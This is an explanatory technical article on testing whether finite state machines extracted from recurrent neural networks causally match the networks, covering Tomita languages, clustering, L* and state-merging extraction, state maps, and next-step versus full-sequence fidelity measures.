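# Causal faithfulness tests for automata extracted from recurrent neural networks

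## Recurrent networks, state machines and the claim under test

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its memory forward as a list of numbers called the hidden vector. A finite state machine also reads one symbol at a time, but its only memory is which of a small number of states it is in. In papers from 1991 and 1992, Giles and colleagues sorted the hidden vectors of trained networks into clusters and treated each cluster as a state, which gave them a machine that a person could check on paper. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the method to these papers.

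An extracted state machine is an explanation of the network, and it may be wrong. In a causal faithfulness test, a researcher changes the network's hidden vector partway through a run, in a way that should correspond to a change of state in the machine, and then checks whether the network continues as the machine predicts.

An RNN consists of an update rule and an output rule:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

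Here $x_t$ is the input symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden vector after that symbol, and $y_t$ is the output. The rule $f$ is the same at every step, and each run begins from a fixed vector $h_0$. The hidden vector must include everything the network carries from one step to the next. For a network with several layers, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) joins the layers' vectors into one. An LSTM (long short-term memory, a common recurrent design) also carries a second set of numbers, called cell values, so the hidden vector includes those too.

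All predictions of a recurrent network pass through $h_t$, as Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) stress in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. A transformer (the design behind most current language models) instead reads the whole input again at each step. If a researcher replaces all of $h_t$ in an RNN, no information from the earlier inputs remains to affect later predictions.

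A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, which together form the set $Q$, and it reads symbols from an alphabet $\Sigma$. Every run begins in the start state $q_0$, and some of the states, the set $F$, count as accepting. The transition function $\delta$ gives the next state for every pair of a state and a symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in a state from $F$ after reading the whole string. Its language is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if it is the language of some DFA.

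A Moore machine assigns an output symbol to each state, whereas a DFA only labels each state "accept" or "reject". A Mealy machine assigns an output symbol to each transition, so its output depends on the current state and the symbol just read. An RNN of the form above computes $y_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so its natural counterpart is a Moore machine.

### Two small machines

Two machines over the alphabet {0, 1} serve as examples throughout. The parity machine accepts strings with an even number of 1s. Its states are Even (start, accepting) and Odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The last-symbol machine accepts strings that end in 1. Its states are Other (start) and One (accepting). From either state, a 1 leads to One and a 0 leads to Other. The two machines run on the string 1101 as follows.

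| Symbol read | start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | Even | Odd | Even | Even | Odd | reject |
| Last-symbol machine | Other | One | One | Other | One | accept |

Both have two states, but they use their memory in opposite ways. The parity machine never loses a change of state: flip it at any point and every later answer flips. The last-symbol machine loses everything at the next symbol. (As a Mealy machine it would need only a single state, because the transition itself can carry the answer.)

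A network for parity is easy to build by hand. Its hidden vector can be a single number that starts at 0 and follows the update $h_t = |h_{t-1} - x_t|$, and the network accepts when that number is 0. Trained networks are much more complicated, with hidden vectors of dozens or hundreds of numbers that all change at once.

### When two histories are in the same state

At any point in a sequence, the history is the symbols before that point, and a continuation is the symbols after it together with the outputs they produce. A distinguishing suffix for two histories is a string of continuation symbols that leads to different outputs when appended to each history. The suffix can be empty, since the outputs may already differ. Two histories are equivalent if no suffix distinguishes them.

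The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, states that a language is regular exactly when this relation sorts histories into finitely many classes. The number of classes equals the number of states in the language's smallest DFA, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Each state of this minimal DFA therefore corresponds to a set of histories after which the same continuations lead to acceptance. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a thesis on extraction, uses this corollary as a working definition, treating two prefixes as equivalent if they lead to the same state of the minimal DFA.

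The histories 1 and 11 lead to different outputs in the parity machine whatever suffix follows, but 1 and 10 lead to different outputs in the last-symbol machine only if no symbol follows. So a researcher who changes the state of a last-symbol network and checks the output one symbol later will see no effect, even though the state did change.

Other languages have the reverse problem, where the difference between two histories shows up late. One example is the language of strings that do not contain 000. The histories 1 and 10 both belong to it, and they still do after one more symbol, whether 0 or 1. Only a suffix that begins with 00 can distinguish them.

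*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that one-step checks can be badly misleading. One example is a hypothetical version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always picks a column at random contains no information about the board, yet with 1,000 rows its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. Similarly, transformers trained on Manhattan taxi routes proposed legal turns nearly 100% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs looked little like the real one. The same problem applies to RNNs, because it depends on the language and the length of the suffixes needed to distinguish states.

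There is some evidence that trained RNNs sort histories in the Myhill–Nerode way. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on parity, using all sequences up to length 10. (Their machine outputs 1 for odd, which only relabels the states.) During training, the network first built a tree with a separate hidden vector for each history, and then many of those vectors merged. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. Once the merging had left finitely many states, the network answered correctly on sequences far longer than any in training.

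### The Tomita languages

The language of strings without 000 is one of seven that have become the standard testbed for extraction. They come from *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (Tomita, 1982), whose method adjusted an automaton step by step, with no neural network involved, until the automaton accepted all the positive sample strings and none of the negative ones.

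| No. | Strings in the language | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 5 |

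The counts include the dead state, from which no further input can lead to acceptance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a range of three to six states, which does not fit the languages as they list them. Weiss and colleagues report that the largest automaton has five states.

The Tomita languages are useful because the correct automaton for each is known, so researchers can compare it with the extracted one. The languages also differ in how rare their members are. Hardly any random strings are in language 1, while about a third of long ones are in language 6. The set is still used, for instance in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). But the languages are very easy to extract. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each and recovered the correct automaton every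 time in under two seconds. Success on this set is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, and is little evidence that it will work on harder languages.

### Three claims about an extracted machine

Someone who uses a state machine to explain a recurrent network may be making a claim about outputs, readability or causes, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

The output claim is that the machine and the network give the same outputs on the same strings. Weiss and colleagues aim for this when they look for a DFA that is "observably equivalent" to the network. Even this is hard to establish, because test sets are finite. One of their LSTMs, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings but also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

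The readability claim is that the machine's state can be recovered from the hidden vector. It needs a state map: a rule $\varphi$ that assigns each hidden vector to one state of the machine, so that $\varphi(h_t)$ is the state the machine has reached after the same symbols. (How to choose the map is a matter for the extraction method.)

Matching outputs do not guarantee this. For example, a four-state machine that tracks both parity and the last symbol could be proposed as an explanation of the one-number parity network above. Its outputs would match the network's on every string, but no map could recover the last symbol from the hidden vector, because the network does not store it.

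Minimising the machine removes that flaw, but the hidden states of a trained network may still not match the minimal machine's states well. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 random regular languages and fitted decoders from the hidden vectors to the states of the minimal DFA. Accuracy was in general not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Flexible decoders did no better than linear ones. Accuracy rose when the researchers merged small groups of states, and they concluded that the networks had learned a coarser machine. But by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states of a minimal DFA, some suffix is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that had merged the two states would therefore misclassify some string, so either these networks made errors that testing missed or the difference survived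 in a form that the decoders did not find.

There is some theoretical reason to expect readable states. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN that robustly models a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton. Kolen had objected in 1994 that hidden vectors that start close together may drift apart exponentially, so a single cluster seems to have two different successors on the same symbol. Wang and colleagues tested this concern on the Tomita languages and found extraction very insensitive to the starting values of the hidden layer. Their result is reassuring for small networks on small languages, but it does not answer Kolen's objection in general.

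The causal claim is that changing the network's hidden vector changes its behaviour in the same way that changing the machine's state would change the machine's behaviour. In an intervention, the researcher sets some internal quantity to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use addition to explain the most useful kind, the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain location in it holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the values at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

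The same experiment works for parity. A network that has read 10 should be in state Odd, and one more 1 should bring it to Even and make it accept. Before that last 1 arrives, replace its hidden vector with the one from a run on 11, which belongs to Even. The machine, moved to Even, ends in Odd and rejects, and the network should now reject as well. In general, for a hidden vector $h'$ put in from another run and every continuation $w$,

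$$g(\hat f(h', w)) = \lambda(\hat\delta(\varphi(h'), w)),$$

where $\lambda$ is the machine's output for a state, and the hats mean that the update or transition runs through all the symbols of $w$.

Being able to read a state from the hidden vector does not show that the network uses it. Suppose the vector holds two numbers, $a$ and $c$, which both follow the parity rule, but the output rule uses only $c$. The outputs are all correct, and a decoder that looks at $a$ names the right state every time, yet setting $a$ to the opposite value never changes an output. Geiger and colleagues construct a network to make the same point about probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's internal values. In practice, an unused copy like $a$ may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls "leftover" information from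 earlier processing.

Experiments on transformers support this. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, probes could read the count from certain final-layer positions where replacing the values no longer affected the answer. At some middle-layer positions, replacing the values flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a known four-state random process and used a probe to recover the ideal beliefs about the hidden state. On the easiest sequences, the probe's error (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones, so the probe's low error there is not evidence of what the networks learned in training.

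If an RNN agrees with a minimal DFA on every string, the causal claim adds nothing to the claim that their behavior matches. Two histories that produce the same hidden vector have the same future, so they share a DFA state, and an exact state map exists for all the vectors that runs can reach. Replacing the whole hidden vector with one from another run makes the network continue that other run, which the DFA predicts correctly by assumption. In practice, evidence of matching behavior does not establish the causal claim, because nobody can test every string, researchers seldom fit the exact map, and many interventions change only part of the vector or insert an average that no run produced.

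## Extracting the machine and fixing the map from hidden vectors to states

A causal test needs both a machine and a map from hidden vectors to the machine's states. Every extraction method produces a machine, but researchers working on extraction often pay little attention to the map because their aim is a machine that classifies strings correctly. To swap hidden vectors, a researcher must therefore recover the map from the extraction or build one afterwards.

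### Clustering hidden vectors

The oldest method, which Wang and colleagues describe in their study of the Tomita languages, has three steps. It first runs the network on many strings, records the hidden vector after every symbol, and clusters these vectors. Then, for each cluster and input symbol, it counts which clusters the vectors move to next and keeps only the most frequent destination. Finally, it minimises the resulting machine with a standard algorithm that merges states no suffix can distinguish.

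In the early 1990s, researchers formed the clusters by cutting the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. With $q$ intervals and $N$ units, this gives $q^N$ cells, which is manageable for 8 units but not for 50. Weiss and colleagues tried this method with two intervals per unit. After 1,000 seconds they had no complete machine, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. Later work mostly uses k-means, which places $K$ centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre.

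The machine also needs a start state and a set of accepting states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses k-means as a baseline. In that baseline, the start state is the cluster that contains the network's initial vector, and a cluster is an accepting state if the network accepts at a majority of its vectors.

Clustering leaves a complete state map behind:

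$$\varphi(h) = \mu(c(h)),$$

where $c(h)$ is the cluster whose centre is nearest to $h$, and $\mu$ gives the state into which minimisation put that cluster. It is easy to lose $\mu$, because a minimisation routine may return a machine with new state names and no record of the old ones.

The main danger is setting $K$ too small. For example, an automaton for the language of strings without 000 needs four states: "none", "one" and "two" for the number of 0s at the end of the string, and "dead" once 000 has appeared. Suppose k-means puts the vectors for "one" and "two" into the same cluster. The network accepts at both, so its outputs don't reveal the error. On another 0, the "one" vectors move to "two", which is in the same cluster, while the "two" vectors move to "dead". In random strings "one" is roughly twice as common as "two", so the counts for these transitions might be 200 and 100. Keeping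 the most frequent destination then gives a loop from the cluster to itself on 0, and the machine accepts 000.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this route succeeds. For each Tomita language, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden vectors and tried every $K$ from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. On average, 75% of extractions gave a correct machine, and the lowest rate was 50%, on language 3. Some of the failures on language 3 came from the experimental design. The training strings had at least three symbols, and the machine extracted for language 3 needed six states to reflect this, so $K$ = 3, 4 and 5 could not have worked.

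They also found that an extracted machine can be more accurate than its network. After ten rounds of training on language 3, the network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings of length 200, while the extracted machine made no errors. The machine is useful as a classifier, but it is wrong as an explanation of that network. Keeping only the most frequent transitions can leave the network's mistakes out of the extracted machine.

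### Learning from queries

Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) learns a DFA by putting two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each of several histories and a column for each of several suffixes. Each entry records whether the language contains the history followed by the suffix. Two histories with different rows must be in different states. For the language without 000, the table starts with the empty history and the empty suffix. The strings 0 and 1 are both in the language, so the algorithm first proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything. The teacher returns 000. Adding the endings 0 and 00 as columns then separates four states:

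| History | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

For any two states, the finished table contains a distinguishing suffix, which a swap test can use as its continuation.

Weiss and colleagues used a trained RNN as the teacher. Membership queries only require running the string through the network. They approximated equivalence queries by building a second machine whose states are regions of the space of hidden vectors, starting with a single region. A program explores the two machines in parallel, looking for two histories that reach the same region but different L\* states. Some suffix distinguishes those two states, but the second machine doesn't distinguish the histories, so at least one machine is wrong. The program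 then runs each history, followed by that suffix, through the network. If the network's output for either string differs from the L\* machine's, that string is a counterexample to the L\* machine. If the outputs match for both, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of points.

Each split adds one region, except the first, which cuts along ten coordinates at once to keep the process from settling too early on a tiny machine. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on 54 random languages, and 36 extractions ended with exactly the target machine, but one ended with a wrong two-state machine despite this precaution.

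The search through hidden vectors is much better than random strings at finding counterexamples. On balanced parentheses, where nearly all random strings are unbalanced, the machine extracted from a GRU (gated recurrent unit, another common recurrent design) using this search agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings and handled nesting up to depth 8. The machine extracted using random strings agreed on 87.12% and handled nesting up to depth 2. K-means with up to 100 clusters gave machines that only roughly matched the language to depth 3.

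If the exploration ends without conflict, it pairs each region with a single L\* state, which gives a state map. Weiss and colleagues return the L\* machine without using this map, and they note that the machine built from regions is often less accurate. The exploration continues from only one hidden vector per region, so it checks few of the region's vectors. If time runs out before the exploration ends, as it did for their email network, the regions and the L\* states need not match at all.

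An L\* extraction that relies on random strings never looks at a hidden vector, so it leaves no map. The repair is a labelling procedure that Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, wrote down for automata they already knew, and which works just as well for an extracted machine:

1. Start the network at $h_0$ and the machine at $q_0$, and store the pair $(h_0, q_0)$.
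2. Feed the same symbol to both, and store the new hidden vector with the new machine state.
3. Repeat to the end of the string, and for many strings.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the machine state from the hidden vector. This classifier is the state map.

The labels come from the machine, so if its output differs from the network's at some point in a string, the labels around that point are suspect. Leaving such strings out is sensible when fitting the map, but any test must include them, or it will miss the cases where the explanation fails.

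### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Clustering groups hidden vectors into states. Merrill and Tsilivis instead start with a machine that fits a sample of strings but does not generalize, and then shrink it. They run the network on the sampled strings and build a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix of every string. The strings 10 and 11, for instance, give four states: empty, 1, 10 and 11. Each state stores the network's accept-or-reject output for its prefix and the hidden vector after it. The tree matches the network on these prefixes and rejects every other string.

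They then merge states $q_i$ and $q_j$, with hidden vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, when

$$q_i \in F \iff q_j \in F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(h_i, h_j) > 1 - \kappa.$$

To merge two prefixes, the network must classify them the same way and their hidden vectors must point in nearly the same direction. In the parity machine, 11 can merge with the empty prefix, which creates a loop and extends the machine to strings that were not in the sample. The last step is to minimise the machine.

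Merrill and Tsilivis used $\kappa = 0.01$, which is reasonable for their networks. The units take values between −1 and 1, and long training tends to push them towards these extremes. If all 100 units were exactly −1 or 1, two vectors differing in one unit would have a cosine of 0.98, so a threshold of $1 - \kappa = 0.99$ separates these vectors. Units in real networks only come close to the extremes, and Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of this bound that allows for the difference.

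With 300 sampled strings, the method recovered the correct machine for Tomita languages 1 to 6 on every run. On language 7 it recovered the correct machine in three of five runs, with a mean accuracy of 99.62%, compared with 57% for the k-means baseline. The result depends heavily on the threshold $\kappa$. On language 2, setting $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string, while $\kappa = 0.01$ gave a correct machine with extra states, which minimisation removed.

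When two states merge, the surviving state keeps only one of their hidden vectors, so the vector attached to a state depends on the order of merging. A new hidden vector could be mapped to the state whose stored vector is closest in direction, but it is better to store the vectors of all the merged prefixes and fit the map to those. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which extends the method to real-valued inputs, similarly keeps a box for each state, meaning a range for every coordinate, that contains all the hidden vectors merged there. Its extracted automata fully matched the networks on all seven Tomita languages. But the boxes can overlap, and a vector in two boxes has no unique state.

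Merging can also leave a state with two transitions on the same symbol. A standard conversion makes the machine deterministic again, but each new state stands for a set of old states, and one old state can belong to several sets. The stored vectors then no longer determine the state, so the researcher should discard them and label hidden vectors again by running the network and the final machine side by side.

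### Splitting clusters whose transitions conflict

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, by Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, uses clustering again and adds a repair for conflicting transitions. A transducer is a state machine that rewrites one string as another, for example by turning a verb and its grammatical tags into the inflected form. The network predicts each output symbol from the current hidden vector and the next input symbol, so its natural counterpart is a Mealy machine.

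The method first aligns the letters of each input word with those of its output, and trains a simple one-layer RNN on the aligned pairs. A penalty during training limits how much the network's weights can increase the distance between two vectors, which encourages hidden vectors to form groups. The method then collects hidden vectors from the training words and from made-up words that cover more of the possible inputs, and uses k-means to sort them into at least 50 clusters.

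The program then splits clusters whose transitions conflict. Starting from the initial state, it looks in each cluster for an input symbol with two or more different transitions that each occur more often than a set threshold. If it finds one, it fits a classifier (an SVM or logistic regression) to separate the vectors that take one transition from those that take another, and uses it to divide the whole cluster. In the 000 example, the classifier would separate the 200 "one" vectors from the 100 "two" vectors, and the machine would stop accepting 000. Clusters that led into the old cluster may now lead to both halves, so the program checks them again. It treats conflicting transitions below the threshold as noise and deletes them. Finally, it removes unreachable states and minimises the machine.

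The resulting map rescales the vector as in the extraction, finds the nearest centre, applies any classifiers that split that cluster, and looks up the corresponding state in the minimised machine. A vector in a cluster that the program removed has no state, and a test should count such vectors instead of silently dropping them.

On word inflection, the extracted transducers sometimes match those that linguistics students wrote by hand. Both have an accuracy of 0.865 on Cebuano, but on Ingrian the extracted transducers score 0.438 and the handwritten ones 0.929. The extracted transducers do much worse at predicting pronunciation from spelling, with accuracies from 0.057 for Korean to 0.598 for Romanian. One reason is that the network reads left to right and must output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it reads the next letter.

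These scores compare the transducer's outputs with the correct answers, not with the network's outputs, so they do not measure how well the transducer explains the network. The training penalty also makes it easier to extract a transducer from these networks than from ordinary ones. The splitting procedure does carry over to causal testing, because it uses the conflict as evidence that a cluster covers more than one state, whereas a majority vote would hide the conflict.

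Some other methods build the map into the network. Quantised bottleneck networks, for example, force every hidden vector into one of finitely many codes. Others merge vectors within a fixed distance to make proofs possible.

### Do hidden vectors group by machine state?

All of these maps rely on the assumption that hidden vectors for the same machine state lie close together, or at least that a simple boundary separates them from the rest. Two large studies tested this assumption before 2025, and their results seem to conflict.

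Michalenko and colleagues trained each network on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. Their decoders often failed to recover the states of the minimal DFA, which had up to 14. To find out which states the decoders confused, they repeatedly merged the pair whose merger most improved decoding, until two states were left. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to be merged were ones the DFA is in while reading a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. Decoding accuracy compares the decoded state with the state the DFA has reached. Transitional accuracy applies the DFA's transition to the previous decoded state and compares the outcome with the next decoded state. Both were high after a few merges.

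Muškardin and colleagues found much cleaner groups. They used 59 languages: five from earlier work and 54 from random machines with up to 12 states. For each language they trained 24 networks, covering four recurrent designs and three sizes, and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They labelled about 10,000 hidden vectors per network by running network and machine side by side. Then they scored each cluster $k$ by its ambiguity,

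$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q \in Q} p_{q,k} \log_{|Q|} p_{q,k},$$

where $p_{q,k}$ is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to machine state $q$. A cluster with vectors from only one state scores 0, and one with an even mix of all states scores 1. The mixed cluster in the 000 example, with 200 vectors from one state and 100 from another in a four-state machine, would score 0.46. A result is perfect if every cluster scores 0.

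| Method | Sees the state labels? | Perfect results among 1,350 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 1,003 (74%) |
| Logistic regression | yes | 1,235 (91%) |
| K-means with 8 clusters per machine state | no | 783 (58%) |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | no | 1,331 (99%) |

The score in the last row looks best but is the least meaningful, because mean shift, which searches for dense spots among the vectors, sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 vectors, and a cluster of one or two vectors is almost bound to be pure. The logistic regression result is more impressive because the classifier has flat boundaries and had only one region per state. However, it was scored on the same vectors it was fitted on, so the result shows that a map exists for that sample, but not whether the map works on new strings. K-means had a low average ambiguity of 0.018, but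 its worst case was 0.67, and a map that ambiguous would make a swap test worthless.

The two studies most likely disagree because they trained their networks differently. Muškardin and colleagues trained each network on 50,000 words, fifty times as many as Michalenko and colleagues used, and stopped only after three rounds of perfect accuracy on validation data. In the networks they followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. This is consistent with the suspicion that some of Michalenko's networks had merged states because they had not fully learned the language. Merrill and Tsilivis found a related effect. Automata became easier to extract from networks that continued training after reaching 100% accuracy.

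The type of network matters too. In the experiments by Muškardin and colleagues, GRUs had the cleanest groups of hidden vectors, and simple networks with unbounded (ReLU) units had the worst. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* avoids gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs on the grounds that their next hidden state depends on more than the current one. That is true of an LSTM only if its cell values are not counted as part of the hidden state, and it is not true of a GRU.

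The hypothesis holds less well for context-free languages. When Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues added these languages in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), published a year after their first version, clustering accuracy dropped substantially. No finite machine can fully represent some context-free languages, such as balanced parentheses, because they require memory that grows with the depth of nesting. The researchers conclude that clustering is not a reliable abstraction for networks that process natural language.

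These studies showed that groups often exist but did not explain why k-means needed so many clusters per state. In 2025, van Rossem and Saxe gave a reason. In their analysis, vectors whose histories agree on all future outputs merge only if the histories are long enough, the network began with small weights, and it saw enough data. Vectors for short histories therefore tend to stay separate, and vectors for some pairs of long histories never merge either. Their trained parity network had far more than two distinct states, which minimisation reduced to two. A single machine state is thus likely to cover several separate clumps of hidden vectors.

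### Choosing, fitting and freezing

Overestimating the number of states is safer than underestimating it, because minimisation can remove a redundant state, but only a method that includes splitting can separate two states that a cluster has mixed. With k-means, this means starting with $K$ well above the expected number of states and raising it until the minimised machine stops changing. With state merging, it means using a small $\kappa$. However, if there are so many clusters that many hold only a few vectors, the map is close to a list of memorised histories and will generalise poorly to new ones.

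A state with conflicting transitions should be split if the rarer transition occurs too often to be noise. No threshold suits every dataset, so *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* tried values from 2 to 50 occurrences for each one, as well as no splitting. The researcher should report how many transitions the method discarded, because each is a step where the network did something the machine does not do. If conflicts keep appearing after many splits, the network may not be following a finite machine.

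A careful extraction needs separate sets of sequences for fitting the clusters, the map and the machine, for choosing settings such as $K$ and the thresholds, and for running the tests. The transducer work follows this pattern. For Cebuano it used 420 words for training, 58 for choosing among up to 100 combinations of extraction settings, and 111 for the final score. The best of 100 combinations on 58 words will score well partly by luck, so only the score on the 111 words is informative. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, clustered hidden vectors collected in the testing phase and scored the machines on the same test set. That does little harm with the Tomita languages, where the right machine is known, but on a real task it would inflate the score.

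Before using the last set, the researcher should freeze everything that determines a state: the rescaling of the vectors, the cluster centres, any splitting classifiers, the record of which clusters minimisation merged, and the machine itself. If the map can still change when a swapped vector leads to the wrong continuation, the researcher can always turn that failure into a success by assigning the vector to another state. Changing the map after a failure is legitimate, but the new map then needs new test sequences.

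The test should also use prefixes that did not occur in the fitting set, including much longer ones. Holding out different strings is not enough, because an RNN produces the same hidden vector whenever it reads the same prefix. Over a two-letter alphabet there are only 14 non-empty prefixes of up to three symbols, and any two samples of strings will share most of them, so some test vectors will be exact copies of vectors used to fit the map. Merrill and Tsilivis built their prefix trees from strings of length 10 and tested the machines on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. Longer strings are a risk for the map as well as for the machine. Muškardin and colleagues cite earlier work by Zeng and Smyth in which clusters became unstable on longer sequences, although in their own experiments ambiguity stayed constant as long as the network remained accurate.

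## Next-step and full-sequence fidelity

Once a researcher has frozen the machine and the state map, they can measure next-step or full-sequence fidelity. To measure next-step fidelity, they restart the machine at every step from the state that the map assigns to the network's current hidden vector. The network and the machine then both read the next symbol, and the researcher compares where they end up. To measure full-sequence fidelity, the researcher uses a free run, which starts the machine once, in $q_0$, and lets it continue on its own to the end of the string. A machine can score 100% on a next-step measure and close to 0% on a full-sequence one.

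### The measures and what they average over

For the next-step measures, draw a string at random and pick one of its positions at random. Let $h$ be the network's hidden vector just before that position and $x$ the symbol there. Next-step transition fidelity is the probability that the network's next vector maps to the state the machine predicts:

$$F_{\text{trans}} = P\big[\varphi(f(h,x)) = \delta(\varphi(h),x)\big].$$

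Next-step output fidelity is the probability that the restarted machine predicts the network's next output:

$$F_{\text{out}} = P\big[g(f(h,x)) = \lambda(\delta(\varphi(h),x))\big].$$

Here $g$ gives the network's label, such as "accept", and not the score behind it.

For the free-run measures, draw a whole string $w$ of length $n$, and let $q_t$ be the machine's state after $t$ symbols. Final-output agreement and agreement at every position are

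$$F_{\text{final}}(n) = P\big[g(\hat f(h_0,w)) = \lambda(\hat\delta(q_0,w))\big],$$

$$F_{\text{all}}(n) = P\big[g(h_t) = \lambda(q_t) \text{ for every } t = 1,\dots,n\big].$$

The next-step measures average over pairs of a hidden vector and a symbol, so they depend on which vectors the sampled strings reach. Short strings reach only vectors that occur early in a run, and random strings may rarely reach some states. The free-run measures average over whole strings, always starting from $h_0$ and $q_0$, and each figure applies to one string length or a stated mix of lengths. Neither free-run measure uses the state map. To compare states as well as outputs in a free run, a researcher can replace the condition $g(h_t) = \lambda(q_t)$ with $\varphi(h_t) = q_t$.

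In extraction papers, "fidelity" usually means final-output agreement. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), for example, defines it as the share of test strings that the network and the DFA both accept or both reject, and reports it separately from the DFA's accuracy on the true language. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* uses a stricter rule when it compares its transducers with the correct answers, counting a word only if the whole output string is right. If each letter of a ten-letter word were independently right 95% of the time, the whole word would be right only about 60% of the time.

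Useless machines can score perfectly on some of these measures. A single-state machine has a transition fidelity of 100%, because every vector maps to that state before and after every step, although its output fidelity shows that it is a poor match. At the other extreme, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* points out that a state-merging algorithm can match any finite set of strings perfectly, and it recommends considering the machine's size as well.

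### Zero error at every step is enough

Let $R$ be the set of all hidden vectors that the network can reach from $h_0$ by reading some string. Assume that

1. the start states match: $\varphi(h_0) = q_0$;
2. there is no next-step error: $\varphi(f(h,x)) = \delta(\varphi(h),x)$ for every $h$ in $R$ and every symbol $x$;
3. the outputs match: $g(h) = \lambda(\varphi(h))$ for every $h$ in $R$.

Then $\varphi(h_t) = q_t$ at every position of every string. The proof is by induction on $t$. For $t = 0$ the claim is the first assumption. If it holds for $t-1$, then

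$$\varphi(h_t) = \varphi(f(h_{t-1},x_t)) = \delta(\varphi(h_{t-1}),x_t) = \delta(q_{t-1},x_t) = q_t.$$

The second equality holds by the second assumption, and the third by the induction hypothesis. By the third assumption, $g(h_t) = \lambda(\varphi(h_t)) = \lambda(q_t)$, so the outputs also agree for strings of any length.

The extraction method of van Rossem and Saxe meets all three conditions by construction because it treats every distinct hidden vector as a separate state, but the resulting machine is finite only if training has merged the vectors. Vafa and colleagues prove a similar result that does not depend on hidden vectors. If a model's set of possible next symbols is exactly right after every valid prefix, the model generates the right language.

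The second assumption is about states, and perfect next-step outputs don't guarantee that it holds. Suppose a network perfectly recognises the language of strings without 000, and a map correctly sorts its vectors into "none", "one", "two" and "dead". The extracted machine has one wrong transition, which leads from "none" back to "none" on a 0 instead of to "one". Both states are accepting, so the next output is still right and next-step output fidelity is 100%. But in a free run the machine never leaves "none", so it accepts every string. About 99.97% of random strings of length 100 contain 000, so the machine's final output matches the network's on only about 0.03% of strings of that length.

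Transition fidelity barely detects this error. On average, the network passes through the faulty transition four times before 000 first appears. After that it stays in "dead", where the machine is always right. Transition fidelity is therefore about 96% on random strings of length 100 and 99.6% on strings of length 1,000, although the same transition is faulty in both cases. It is better to report transition fidelity separately for each state-symbol pair. Here the pair of "none" and 0 would score 0%.

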